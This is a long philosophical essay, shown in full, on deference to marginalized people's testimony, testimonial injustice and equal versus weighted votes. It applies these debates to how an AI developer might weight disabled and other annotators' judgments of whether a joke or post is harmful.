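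Pearlman and Williams reply that full understanding is too much to demand, because the owner has never had the experiences behind the customer's claim. They add that the owner does learn something about the reason, which is that the sign is wrong because of how it treats non-binary people. This may be enough to justify the owner's belief, but it doesn't help the owner much to judge the next sign. In a scene they discuss, an employee asks why the sign is coming down, and the owner can only say that a non-binary customer said it was offensive and didn't have time to explain.

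The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) gives a better reply. If understanding is valuable, people shouldn't settle for testimony, but it doesn't follow that they should refuse it. Accepting a reliable verdict doesn't reduce a person's understanding and may lead to more. Chamberlain makes a similar point about Peter, who is more likely to work out why the men are sexist once he accepts that they are. Pearlman and Williams agree that the owner may read up on the subject after deferring, so long as the aim isn't to undermine the customer's claim.

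Paulina Sliwa questions Hills's account of understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills can't account for the importance of personal experience because Hills focuses on giving and following explanations and on drawing conclusions. On Sliwa's view, the customer could understand what is wrong with the sign without being able to explain it.

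Chamberlain thinks that people often have moral intuitions they can't explain, and that marginalized people are no exception. He cites studies by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people immediately condemned offensive but harmless actions, could not say why, and did not change their minds. But the studies also give a reason for caution, because some people who can't explain a judgment may have no good reason for it. Chamberlain proposes that philosophers begin by trusting marginalized people and then examine the judgments with them over a long period, accepting that the trust will sometimes prove misplaced.

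People making a joint decision often can't wait until everyone understands. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, describe a committee that is hiring a philosopher and has agreed to look for philosophical excellence. The philosophers on the committee favor one candidate. The dean, who comes from another field, can't see why the candidate's work is excellent, so he threatens to block the appointment. He is following the rule "convince me, or you must be wrong", though he thinks he is being conscientious.

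Jones and Schroeter argue that moral competence, too, may vary from one area to another. Someone who understands justice in public life may be a poor judge of justice in the family. They add that people in dominant positions tend to trust their own judgment too much. But their example is easier than most moral disputes, because the committee has already agreed on what to look for and the dean can check the philosophers' training. People who disagree about a joke may disagree about both what counts as harm and who is an expert on it.

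### Weight without deference

In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole defend standpoint theory but reject deference. They argue that habitual deference leads to epistemic laziness, a settled lack of curiosity. José Medina traced this vice to arrogance, but Tilton and Toole think people can also become lazy by underestimating what they could learn. An owner who always defers never learns to recognize a harmful sign, and leaves all the work of getting things right to people who are already overburdened.

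Such an owner is also a less useful ally, because he can't explain the decision to people who might listen to him. Tilton and Toole mention Grandfathers for Yes, a group of older Irish men who campaigned for abortion rights before Ireland repealed its constitutional ban. If men had simply deferred to women and kept quiet, the campaign would have lost these advocates. Tilton and Toole support their claim about laziness with examples, not measurements, so many people who defer may go on to learn more.

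They suspect that calls for deference rest on what Tilton calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. According to this thesis, socially dominant people cannot escape their ignorance of important facts about the oppression of others. Tilton derives it from two premises:

- Only people in a marginalized social position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
- People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.

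Tilton rejects the first premise and argues from history that the conclusion is false. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist, argued that rape was a means of social control. Angela Davis pointed out that Brownmiller also relied on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. But Gerda Lerner, another white feminist, had already criticized that myth in 1972. Brownmiller's social position may help explain her mistake, but did not make it inevitable.

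Pearlman and Williams can defend a duty to defer without the thesis that outsiders can never fully understand. The vet knows nothing that the flight attendant couldn't have learned by studying medicine. Tilton and Toole themselves accept deference to climate scientists, because most people lack the time to do the research. However, one of Pearlman and Williams's replies to Hills does assume the thesis. If Tilton is right, that reply is weaker, but the owner may still have to defer because he currently knows less than the customer.

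Instead of deference, Tilton and Toole recommend giving "special weight" to what marginalized people say when their marginalization is relevant to the topic. The weight should match the speaker's advantage in knowledge, though Tilton and Toole don't say how to measure it. A hearer who finds a claim surprising should ask why the speaker believes it, but may still disagree. The same applies when a marginalized person challenges progressive opinion. Tilton and Toole describe their overall position as a call for inclusion, by which they mean bringing excluded people into an inquiry as lasting participants.

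The two sides' practical advice differs most when the customer gives no reasons. Pearlman and Williams would have the café owner believe the customer, while Tilton and Toole would have the owner treat the claim as strong evidence and try to find out why it might be true. Both sides want to avoid what Nora Berenstain calls epistemic exploitation, in which privileged people compel marginalized people to educate them about oppression. Pearlman and Williams fear that demanding reasons will add to this burden, but Tilton and Toole fear that deference will, because marginalized people then have to supply every answer. The owner could avoid both problems by reading what non-binary people have already written about such signs.

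### Who gets asked

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to deference for a different reason. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls that Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she had been planning because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and he did not grow up in the kind of poor neighborhood Helen had in mind. His parents entered the United States as skilled workers, which helped him get a good education. These advantages made his life unlike the lives Helen wanted to write about, and they also made her more likely to be talking to him.

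Táíwò calls the general problem elite capture. A group's most advantaged members gain control of its political agenda and resources, and deferring to whoever is in the room gives them more control. He grants that the person deferred to may still know more than anyone else present, and that deference is often better than what came before. But he also writes that "oppression is not a prep school," and he thinks humiliation and deprivation are more likely to damage people than to educate them.

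Elite capture could easily affect a panel of annotators. A developer that recruits disabled people online will mostly reach those with a computer, a decent internet connection and some free time. It will probably miss people with severe intellectual disabilities and many who live in institutions. If each disabled annotator's vote then counts as four, only the people the developer reached will gain influence, and those it missed will still have none. Pearlman and Williams accept a duty to seek out different members of marginalized groups, but they say their account doesn't cover how people come to be included in the discussion.

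Táíwò would rather build new rooms than ask for deference, and his example is Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city changed its water source, and within a month residents complained that their tap water was discolored and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency maintained that it was safe. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbors, and showed that an agency report on lead levels was fraudulent. Their complaints led to an inquiry in which they took part, and the tests provided the proof, so they did not need anyone to defer to them or to understand how it felt to be poisoned. Few moral disputes can be settled this way, because laboratory tests cannot show, for example, whether a joke is harmful.

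### Experience instead of identity

The zetetic argument, named after a term for norms of inquiry, is about whom to ask about oppression. Cardiff University published it on a blog in 2024. If an inquirer knows only which people belong to an oppressed group, it makes sense to ask them, because they are more likely to have the relevant experience, incentives and friends. Their answers should be more accurate on average than those of members of the dominant group or people chosen at random.

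But belonging to the group is only a rough guide. Suppose two people belong to the same racial minority, and one has suffered discrimination while the other has avoided it, perhaps because of great wealth or a recent move from a country where their race was no disadvantage. The inquirer should ask the one who has suffered it. The inquirer should rely largely on people's experience, incentives and friends instead of their identity, which still counts for a little as a stand-in for whatever the inquirer can't observe. By the same argument, the inquirer should prefer a member of a dominant group who has worked hard to learn from others to a member of the oppressed group who knows little about the subject.

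This approach would have sent Helen to someone other than Táíwò. It would be demanding for a developer, though, who would have to question annotators about their disabilities and the worst things colleagues have said to them to find out who has the relevant experience. Some would reasonably refuse to answer, and others might invent experiences if doing so brought them work. The argument also doesn't cover how to weigh answers once everyone has given one, and it leaves open the possibility that moral reasons justify something closer to full deference.

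### From hearers to vote counts

These philosophers mostly write about a listener who can ask questions and change their mind, but a developer who only counts answers can do neither. Still, each position suggests a rule for counting. In the joke example, 62 of 100 judges say the joke is harmless, and the 38 who call it harmful include all ten disabled judges.

| Position | Rule for counting | Verdict on the joke |
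|---|---|---|
| Defer (Pearlman and Williams; Chamberlain) | The group's answer decides questions about its own marginalization | Harmful, because all ten agree |
| Give special weight (Tilton and Toole) | Each disabled judge's answer counts as more than one vote | Harmful if it counts as more than 3.4 votes |
| Include (Tilton and Toole) | The disabled judges explain their view, then everyone votes again with one vote each | Harmful if at least 13 of the 62 change their minds |
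| Choose by experience (Cardiff University) | Each judge's weight depends on their own experience, incentives and friends | Depends on which judges have the experience |

Giving the ten the decisive vote is the most extreme rule, since they would win just as easily against a million people as against 62. That would make sense if everyone else's answers were no evidence at all, as might be the case if the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis were true, but it makes less sense if the ten are only better informed. The rule also needs a cutoff for how much agreement makes a consensus, which Pearlman and Williams don't give. If nine of the ten agree, they would probably let the developer accept the view of the nine. If the ten split evenly, the developer no longer has a duty to defer and is left with the other 90 votes. Pearlman and Williams's idea of acting without believing suggests a milder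 version, in which the developer stops its system from telling the joke but doesn't record the joke as harmful.

Borman's view suggests that everyone should have the final say, but on different questions. The ten would decide whether the joke demeans them, and people who like such jokes would decide how much they would miss the jokes. The developer would still have to decide whether to allow the joke.

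A multiplier responds more gradually to disagreement. If each disabled judge has three votes, the joke is judged harmless by 62 votes to 58. With four votes each, it is judged harmful by 68 to 62. But if two of the ten switched to "harmless", each disabled judge would need more than 5.7 votes for the joke to be judged harmful, because the multiplier would also increase the weight of the two dissenters. If five switched, no multiplier would be large enough to produce a harmful verdict.

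With inclusion, about one in five of the 62 would have to change their minds. Inclusion is also the only one of these rules that always gives the developer reasons as well as verdicts, which could help with jokes that nobody has judged. However, some of the 62 might do what Peter does in Wiland's example and change their votes on the advice of someone they trust, without seeing the reasons for themselves. Suppose ten of them do this, so that the vote is only 52 to 48 for harmless. If the developer then gives each disabled judge one and a half votes, the result becomes 53 to 52 for harmful. But this counts the ten disabled judges' judgments twice, once through the people who deferred to them and again through the multiplier.

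Weighting by experience can produce a different verdict from weighting by identity, even with the same multiplier. Suppose that anyone with long experience of such jokes and their effects gets four votes, and everyone else gets one. Six of the disabled judges have this experience, as do five of the 28 others who called the joke harmful and four of the 62 who called it harmless, perhaps because those four have disabled relatives who tell such jokes themselves. The joke is then judged harmless by 74 votes to 71. If every disabled judge gets four votes and everyone else gets one, it is judged harmful. A developer that knew only which judges were disabled would have to weight by identity.

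## Whether outvoting people can be a testimonial injustice

A developer could conclude that the ten disabled judges know no more about the joke than anyone else and still worry about treating them unfairly. People have often dismissed what disabled people say about their own lives, and a vote of 62 to 38 against them could look like one more dismissal. Whether the vote does them that injustice depends on what makes it unjust to disbelieve someone.

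### Prejudice and credibility

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker 2007) begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that there is female intuition, "and then there are facts". He may mean well, but he gives her word less credibility than the evidence warrants because she is a woman. Fricker calls this a credibility deficit.

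A credibility deficit isn't always an injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up another ethicist on the web, mistakes him for a medical doctor, and so discounts his opinion on a question in moral philosophy. Her error may be careless, but she hasn't wronged him. Fricker thinks the deficit is an injustice only if it comes from prejudice, a generalization that people hold for ethically bad reasons and without proper regard for the evidence.

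Fricker is most concerned with identity prejudice, which is about a person's social group and can affect her in school, work, politics and the courts. Referees at a science journal who are prejudiced against a research method also do an injustice to the scientists who use it, and may ruin their careers, but that prejudice won't affect how the police treat them.

Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial in Alabama in 1935, accused of raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Tom's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. Tom says he used to do chores for Mayella because he felt sorry for her, and that she tried to kiss him. The all-white jury convicts him, and guards later kill him as he tries to escape from prison. Fricker stresses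 that the jurors' prejudice prevents them from believing Tom, so they don't knowingly convict an innocent man.

Tom loses his freedom and then his life, but Fricker thinks the disbelief would wrong him even without these consequences. It insults him as a knower, someone who can give knowledge to others, and she regards this capacity as part of being human.

Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, points out that the jurors are prejudiced against Tom's story as well as against Tom. The story contradicts what they believe about how Black men and white women behave. Lowe imagines a juror who has overcome all his distrust of Black speakers but still holds these beliefs. This juror would find Tom more credible than before and still reject the story as absurd.

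### What the hearer owes

Fricker thinks a hearer's duty is to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence warrants. A hearer who suspects herself of prejudice should raise her judgment to the level she would have reached without it. Suppose Marge tells her future father-in-law something and he is only 40% confident in it, but he would be 80% confident if a man had told him the same thing on the same grounds. He should raise his confidence to 80%, not to 90% to make up for the insult. If he also trusts men too much, even 80% is too high, because his confidence should match the evidence.

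People rarely know their own prejudices this precisely. Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, cites several philosophers who doubt that hearers can spot an unjust judgment or correct it by the right amount. Fricker allows for this by saying that a hearer can also hold a judgment more tentatively, suspend it, or look for more evidence.

Carmona favors talking to the speaker. In one of her examples, a physics teacher suspects that Neetu, the only girl in the class, doesn't understand her team's project. Before giving her a lower grade than the others, he asks her a question that only someone who understood the whole project could answer. She answers it well, and he realizes, without having to work out how prejudiced he was, that he has misjudged her.

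### Where injustice could enter a vote

Counting everyone equally doesn't apply a prejudice to anyone. Being outvoted doesn't show that anyone gave the ten too little credibility, since a trusted witness can be outweighed by several equally trusted ones. But counting is only one step in an institution's decision, and injustice could enter at other steps.

In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that public institutions, as well as individuals, need to be fair hearers. If the police, juries and complaints panels are not, some groups can't contest wrongs against them. In her 2012 article *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Elizabeth Anderson argues that people can unjustly lose credibility even if no hearer is prejudiced. If a society gives one group worse schools, and hearers reasonably treat education as a sign of competence, members of that group will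 seem less credible. More careful listeners won't solve this problem, so the institutions have to change. In the program of the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference, Fricker credits Anderson with extending testimonial injustice from dealings between individuals to social structures.

An annotation project that requires fluent written English could likewise exclude some deaf people whose first language is a sign language. A developer might also leave out disabled people because it assumes they are oversensitive, which would be plain prejudice, or because it never thinks of recruiting them. Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that hearers are answerable for the evidence they should have as well as the evidence they do have. For example, her daughter can't excuse leaving the cat out on a winter night by saying she didn't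 know he was outside, if it was her job to check. Lackey uses this idea to identify what she calls normative testimonial injustice. By that standard, a developer can't defend a label about disabled people by saying that the label matches all the answers the developer chose to collect.

Filtering can have a similar effect after recruitment, even if nobody knows who is disabled. This applies both to OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers and to a program that discounts frequent dissenters. If the researchers share the prejudice that Lowe describes, and find it absurd that a mild joke could do harm, they will tend to reject the people who say it does.

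Equal weights would also be a mistake if good evidence showed that the ten judge such jokes more accurately than the others, because the ten would then get less credibility than the evidence warrants. Lackey thinks that failing to assess someone's credibility can itself be unjust, so it may not be a defence for the developer to say that it only counted answers. She imagines male scientists who form no opinion about whether their female colleagues are reliable because they don't intend to rely on them. A developer that ignores the evidence out of similar contempt does the ten an injustice, but one that has overlooked it is more like Fricker's ethicist with the careless web search.

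The wording of a question can leave people no way to say what is wrong. Suppose a form asks only whether a text contains slurs, threats or insults, and the text calls a wheelchair user an inspiration for buying her own groceries. The disabled judges may find it demeaning, but they have to answer no to all three. The text is then judged harmless by 100 votes to none, and giving the disabled judges' votes any amount of extra weight won't change that. If the developer wrote the form without involving disabled people, this is a small-scale hermeneutical injustice. To fix it, the developer needs better questions, or at least a box for comments.

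Even a well-worded question may not reveal what people think. *Expressive Epistemic Injustice* describes cases where social forces prevent people's stated wants from reflecting their own values and beliefs. A disabled man who has learned to laugh along with his colleagues might mark the joke harmless even though he hates being humiliated. Giving him extra votes would then add weight to an answer that conflicts with his values.

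Finally, before they voted, some of the 62 may have heard disabled colleagues say that such jokes hurt and disbelieved them out of prejudice. If so, those colleagues suffered a testimonial injustice, and its effects reach the label through the vote count. Letting the judges talk before they vote might help, but it could also give the majority another chance to disbelieve the ten. *Multiple Infra-Mini-Publics* (Wagenaar, Poama and Bloks) reports that political theorists worry about this in mini-publics, small groups of citizens who meet to discuss a public question.

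### Testimonial justice as a reason for equal votes

In *Democracy and Epistemic Fairness* (2022), Junyeol Kim argues that testimonial justice is a founding principle of aggregative democracy, which decides by adding up votes. On this view, giving each person a vote is partly a way of treating people fairly as knowers.

If so, testimonial justice initially supports equal votes. Governments that denied women the vote often claimed that women had poor political judgment. Giving each person one vote protects people from such claims, because nobody has to estimate whose judgment is better. A developer that gives each disabled judge four votes makes such an estimate, since it treats every other judge's answer as worth a quarter as much. A developer with the opposite prejudice could use the same method to give each disabled judge a quarter of a vote.

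But this doesn't rule out unequal weights altogether. Fricker's duty requires hearers to match credibility to the evidence, which leads to equal weights only if people are equally reliable, or if nobody can tell who is more reliable without a serious risk of prejudice. The second condition often holds in a national election, but it is less likely to when a developer can check annotators' answers on one narrow subject. So Kim's principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants unequal weights.

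### Whether people can have too much credibility

Fricker acknowledges that prejudice can also give people more credibility than they deserve, but she denies that this normally does them a testimonial injustice. A family doctor whose patients trust him on questions beyond his training may find their trust a burden, but they don't insult him as a knower. Her one exception is a member of a ruling elite whom people have flattered all his life, until he is too arrogant to learn from anyone. Even then, she thinks, no single instance of flattery wrongs him.

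She also rejects the idea that people who get too much credibility take it from others. Wealth and health care can run short, so people need principles for sharing them fairly. She says credibility is "not generally finite in this way", and a hearer can believe one person without believing the next any less.

José Medina agrees that credibility isn't in limited supply, but he thinks judgments about it are comparative. If hearers constantly give members of a dominant group too much credibility, everyone else seems less credible by comparison. His account is often called proportional because it concerns how much credibility people get relative to one another, over time and across a society. Fricker's own example of the trial fits this well. She calls it a "zero-sum contest" between Tom's word and Mayella's, and the jurors couldn't have trusted Mayella as much as they did without distrusting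 Tom.

Lackey argues that credibility is sometimes scarce. If a woman says that a man raped her and he says she consented, usually only one of them can be telling the truth, so believing one means disbelieving the other. She also imagines male scientists who judge their female colleagues exactly as the evidence warrants but, out of sexism, overrate themselves and one another. The women receive the credibility they deserve but still lose every disagreement. Lackey compares this to a government that gives Black citizens the $10,000 tax break they are owed and white citizens $20,000. She calls this kind of wrong distributive testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads people to divide credibility improperly within a group.

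Experts can also get too much credibility. In 1996 an American court convicted Audrey Edmunds, a caregiver, of killing a baby by shaking it, and sentenced her to 18 years, solely because doctors testified that three symptoms could have no other cause. From 2001, researchers found that the symptoms could have other causes, such as infection. Lackey thinks courts should give expert testimony a lot of weight, but that enough other evidence should be able to outweigh it. The same objection applies to giving the ten disabled judges the decisive vote.

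Whether or not credibility is scarce in conversation, it is always scarce in a vote, because only relative weight matters. The ten start with 10% of the voting weight. If each of them gets four votes, they have 40 of 130, or about 31%, and everyone else's share falls. Giving each of the other 90 a quarter of a vote would produce the same shares. *Adjust Both*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, argues that correcting for prejudice sometimes requires lowering one person's credibility as well as raising another's. In a vote, raising one person's relative weight always lowers someone else's.

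This makes Medina's and Lackey's accounts a better fit for voting than Fricker's, but it doesn't show that the ten should have more votes. In an equal count, nobody starts with excess credibility. The developer could itself divide credibility improperly by giving the ten more weight than the evidence supports.

### Whether a bonus would wrong the people it favors

Davis (2016) argues in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* that giving marginalized people too much credibility can wrong them. In one example, a man in a store asks another shopper where to find dryer sheets. She says she doesn't work there, and he replies, "I know you don't work here, but you're a woman!" He overestimates what she knows, and his reason is insulting. In a harsher example from Lackey, people assume that a Black man must be an expert on drugs.

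Davis is mainly concerned with people who are heard only as representatives of their group. In a seminar on an article about Black males, the professor turned to an African American student, the only person of color there, and asked what her experience with this would be. A Latina professor said that her colleagues always singled her out to speak about the Latino population but otherwise ignored her research. Davis calls this compulsory representation. People in this position are included because they fit a description, and anyone else who fit it would do as well. They also end up doing extra work, often unpaid.

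Fricker's remedy doesn't help here, because raising these people's credibility further could make the problem worse. Davis doesn't recommend lowering it either, because that could bring back the usual credibility deficit, which Davis accepts is the more serious harm. The better course is to change the setting, for instance so that the student is no longer the only person of color in the room.

A fixed bonus for disabled judges could wrong them in the same way. If each gets four votes on every question, the developer is assuming, like the man in the store, that belonging to a group makes someone an expert. It is easier to defend a bonus based on evidence that disabled annotators judge a certain kind of joke more accurately. Fricker thinks hearers have to rely on generalizations about social groups, and that this can be entirely proper if the generalizations are sound. Even so, the developer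 would be treating the ten as interchangeable, and they could reasonably object if the developer had an easy way to find out what each of them knew.

Some of the harms Davis describes are less likely in annotation. Nobody pressures annotators to answer in front of a class, and they may never learn how much their answers count, although in that case they also can't object. The extra work is a more realistic concern. A developer that relies on a few disabled annotators for every difficult case will have them read a lot of abuse about people like themselves. It could hire more of them, pay them properly, and ask for their views on subjects other than disability.

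### How much weight to restore

The argument from testimonial injustice is strongest when the process has reduced some people's weight. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of the population, but an unfair screening test leaves only five of them among 100 annotators. If all five call the joke harmful, and the other 95 split in the same proportions as before, "harmful" gets about 35% of the vote. Counting each disabled annotator twice, and each of the others about 0.95 times, brings it back to 38%. The five then have the influence that ten would have had, but "harmless" still wins.

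Even a correction of the right size may leave something wrong. Luzzi argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when two opposed prejudices cancel out and she gets the credibility she is due. Similarly, a bonus that offsets a prejudiced screening test may fix the total without making the test less insulting. The developer should replace the test where possible.

If the ten are more accurate, testimonial justice can require giving their testimony more weight than an equal vote would, but no more than the evidence of their advantage supports. Past disbelief doesn't change this limit. People who wrongly doubted a woman last year may owe her an apology, but if this year they believe her more than the evidence supports, they are making a second mistake.

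The case for a larger correction is strongest when prejudice affected the other votes. Suppose 15 of the 62 would have called the joke harmful if they had believed what disabled colleagues told them. The vote would then have been 53 to 47 for "harmful", and giving each disabled judge about 4.2 votes would produce the same split. The extra votes would only restore the influence that disabled people's testimony should already have had. But if only five of the 62 would have answered differently, the right weight is about 1.9, and the joke is still judged harmless. A developer will seldom know which figure is closer to the truth. It can then follow Fricker's advice and leave the joke unlabeled, or ask the 62 what disabled people have told them about such jokes and why they didn't believe it.

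## The case for equal votes and for votes weighted by stake

Fairness to people as knowers was one reason to start from equal votes. Political equality is another. Even if some people judge better than others, it may be wrong to give them more power for that reason. Philosophers usually direct this objection at John Stuart Mill, who wanted educated people to have extra votes.

### Mill's extra votes

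Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, expected that once nearly everyone could vote, manual labourers would be the great majority of voters, and he feared that the standard of political intelligence would be too low. As Estlund (2008) explains in *Democratic Authority*, Mill proposed giving a vote to anyone who passed a literacy test, and more than one to university graduates, employers and professionals. He mainly wanted to make up for the small number of educated voters, not to put them in charge. Many interpreters think he meant plural voting as a temporary step towards equal suffrage, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to last.

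A developer who gives each disabled judge four votes reasons in much the same way. The argument is that a few people judge better than the rest and would be outvoted if everyone had one vote, so each of them should have more.

Standpoint theorists can reply that Mill's scheme favored people who already had power, while theirs would favor people who lack it. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* notes that Black and Hispanic people score lower than white people on tests of political knowledge, and women lower than men, partly because they have had less access to schooling and other resources. Giving votes to those who pass such tests would therefore take power from many of the people standpoint theorists trust most. The two schemes differ in who benefits, but in both, someone decides whose judgment is better and gives those people more power for that reason.

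### Expertise and authority

Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy." He accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may treat a patient mainly because the patient has consented, but most people have never consented to their government.

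*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) tests the idea that whoever knows best may make the laws. Under that idea, people would only need to decide whether Catholics were correct to settle whether they had a right to rule. If the Catholics were powerful enough, they could decide that for themselves.

Estlund argues that a claim to know better can justify power over others only if it is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A qualified view may be mistaken, but it can't be crazy or vicious, so the claim need not be acceptable to Nazis. He leaves open exactly which views qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them.

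Mill's proposal is a hard case for this test because it is hard to deny that education helps people govern well. Estlund answers that educated people may also have biases that outweigh what they have learned. A government could try to correct for this by choosing graduates who match the population in race, class and gender. But someone might still suspect that the group contains too many racists, or shares a bias that nobody has identified. Estlund thinks this suspicion is reasonable given the history of privileged groups, and that is enough to defeat the proposal even if the suspicion is false.

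He applies the same argument to victims of injustice. They may have a special insight into injustice, but what they have suffered may also have damaged their judgment, and reasonable people can disagree about which matters more. He is less confident here than about graduates, and open to reconsidering, because claiming one special insight sounds less like old-fashioned bigotry than claiming to be wiser overall. He also doesn't insist on equal votes everywhere. A voter in Rhode Island has more influence over the makeup of Congress than one in New York, and he is not sure he would object to that. He treats equal votes as the default because unequal votes add an element of some people ruling others.

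Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, objects that people can suspect hidden biases in an equal electorate too, and an objection that counts against every voting scheme is no reason to prefer one of them. He adds that extra votes need not go to one elite. Judges might have more votes on criminal justice and teachers on education, so the same person would have more say on some questions and less on others. Giving extra weight to disabled people's judgments of jokes about disability is closer to this than to Mill's scheme. Jason Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's test, but he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust because citizens have a right to competent decisions.

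For annotation, the objection about hidden biases is strongest on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how heavily to weigh disabled employees' distress against other people's enjoyment.

### A belief about harm is not a law

Estlund's argument is about power, and a belief gives nobody power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he says that people forming opinions about justice may use whatever sources they think best, whether or not others accept them. A citizen who loses a vote may have to obey the law, but she doesn't have to believe it is right. Similarly, someone who trusts ten disabled people over 62 strangers about a joke is not claiming authority over anyone.

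Standpoint theorists can therefore accept much of what Estlund says. Tilton and Toole's "special weight", for example, concerns what a hearer should believe. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) reject extra votes for the competent in politics, but even they allow that more informed people might have more power when all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know.

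A label starts out as a belief, but other people may be subject to what a developer does with it. Researchers who publish an estimate of how harmful a joke is don't rule anyone. A chatbot that declines to tell the joke limits what users can get from it, but they can still tell the joke themselves or try another chatbot. If an employer punishes staff for messages that a filter marks as harmful, or a government requires the filter, the label has become part of a rule with penalties, and Estlund's test, or something like it, applies.

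Large platforms are a harder case. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think being able to leave gives people real power in large anonymous settings, such as a well-functioning market, but they warn against assuming that leaving is easy. A user whose friends and customers are all on one platform may have little choice but to stay. So the same weighted label could be fine in a research paper but need a much wider justification as a platform's rule.

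Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, defends equal votes by denying that votes are evidence. He argues that elections should show what people want, not which policy is correct. He adopts the philosopher Everett Hall's idea that people may be unequal in intelligence and wealth but are equal as sources of value. This is a good reason for equal votes if the developer is collecting preferences, but not if it is collecting evidence about whether the joke hurts disabled people.

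Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people who know more should get their extra influence by persuading others before the vote. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* reaches a similar position without assuming that everyone is the best judge of their own interests. It argues that people should help discuss their own interests because others can't discuss them properly alone. Leaving out disadvantaged groups also makes it easier for privileged people to avoid hearing what those groups could tell them. This supports giving the ten disabled judges a hearing and one vote each. Most annotation projects, however, collect answers from people who never talk to one another, so equal votes leave the ten with no way to use what they know.

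### Who decides who is marginalized

To give marginalized people extra weight, a developer first has to decide who they are. This is easy in some cases but harder for people with criminal convictions, who often have trouble finding work and, in some places, can't vote. Whether they are a marginalized group or people bearing a deserved penalty is itself a moral dispute. The developer also has to decide which questions each group knows more about. Prenatal screening for Down syndrome, for example, could be a question about disability, about women, or about both.

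This reasoning may be circular. The developer wants marginalized people's help with contested moral questions, but must answer some of those questions to decide whom to ask. It makes that decision because it has power, not because it has special insight. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts' authority can be justified when it makes up for other people's unreliability, but only if those people can adopt a policy of obeying without facing much the same problems. A developer that understands too little about disability to judge the joke may also understand too little to tell which disabled people judge it well.

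One reply is that people who disagree about a particular case can often still agree on the general claim. Many of the 62 judges who called the joke harmless would probably accept that disabled people face discrimination at work. The developer can rely on that without first deciding whether the joke is harmful, so the reasoning isn't circular. The reply is weaker when the group in question is people with criminal convictions, because the general claim about them is as contested as anything the developer might ask them about.

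Standpoint theorists can also reply that equal votes depend on contested judgments. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has given outsiders a weight of zero. Similarly, a developer chooses whom to recruit and what to ask before anyone votes. This is true, but a developer who also sets the weights has one more way to get the result it wants. It could limit this risk by choosing the groups, questions and weights before it sees any answers.

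### When marginalized groups disagree

The problem is worse when two marginalized groups disagree. Suppose a preacher from a small religious minority writes online that gay sex is a sin, and a developer asks 100 people whether the post is hateful. The ten who are gay all say yes, and another ten who share the preacher's religion all say no. The other 80 split 42 to 38 for yes, so the group votes 52 to 48 that the post is hateful.

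If the developer gives each gay judge four votes because the question is about homophobia, the post is judged hateful by 82 votes to 48. If it instead gives each religious judge four votes because the question is about prejudice against their religion, the post is judged not hateful by 78 votes to 52. If it does both, the bonuses cancel out and the other 80 judges decide. The developer can't avoid choosing by looking for the more marginalized group, since the religious group might face more hostility from the police and the gay group more from their families.

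A standpoint theorist could answer that the two groups know different things and that both can be right. The gay judges are likely to know more about how such posts affect gay people, and the religious judges about what it is like to have their beliefs treated as hate. Gay people who grew up in the religion may know a good deal about both, though a small panel may not include any. This answer removes much of the conflict over the facts, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh one group's hurt against the other's freedom to state its beliefs, and neither group's special knowledge settles that.

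### Having to say who you are

Weighting by identity also requires people to reveal their identity. In *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, Flanigan (2022) criticizes the social norm that speakers should disclose their social position and that listeners should believe them more or less because of it. She accepts that oppression can be a source of knowledge and that conversations often benefit from including oppressed people, but objects that the norm usually misleads listeners.

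One reason is that people apply the extra credibility to the wrong subject. A retail worker knows what it is like to live on the minimum wage, but this doesn't make her an expert on whether raising it would cause unemployment. A disabled judge may likewise know how a joke feels without knowing whether banning it would make colleagues kinder.

Flanigan adds that listeners can't tell who has achieved a standpoint. She imagines a mother who wishes politicians would help women stay at home with their children instead of subsidizing daycare. A listener might think the mother has considered the matter carefully or has only absorbed what her community expects of women. Listeners are tempted to give her extra credibility if they agree with her and to explain her view away if they don't.

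The norm also encourages people to exaggerate. The rapper Notorious B.I.G. described his family as too poor to celebrate Christmas, but his mother later told a reporter that they had always celebrated it. Disclosure can also backfire. John McWhorter, a Black critic of what he calls "woke racism", expected some readers to take him more seriously because he is Black and others to dismiss him as self-hating.

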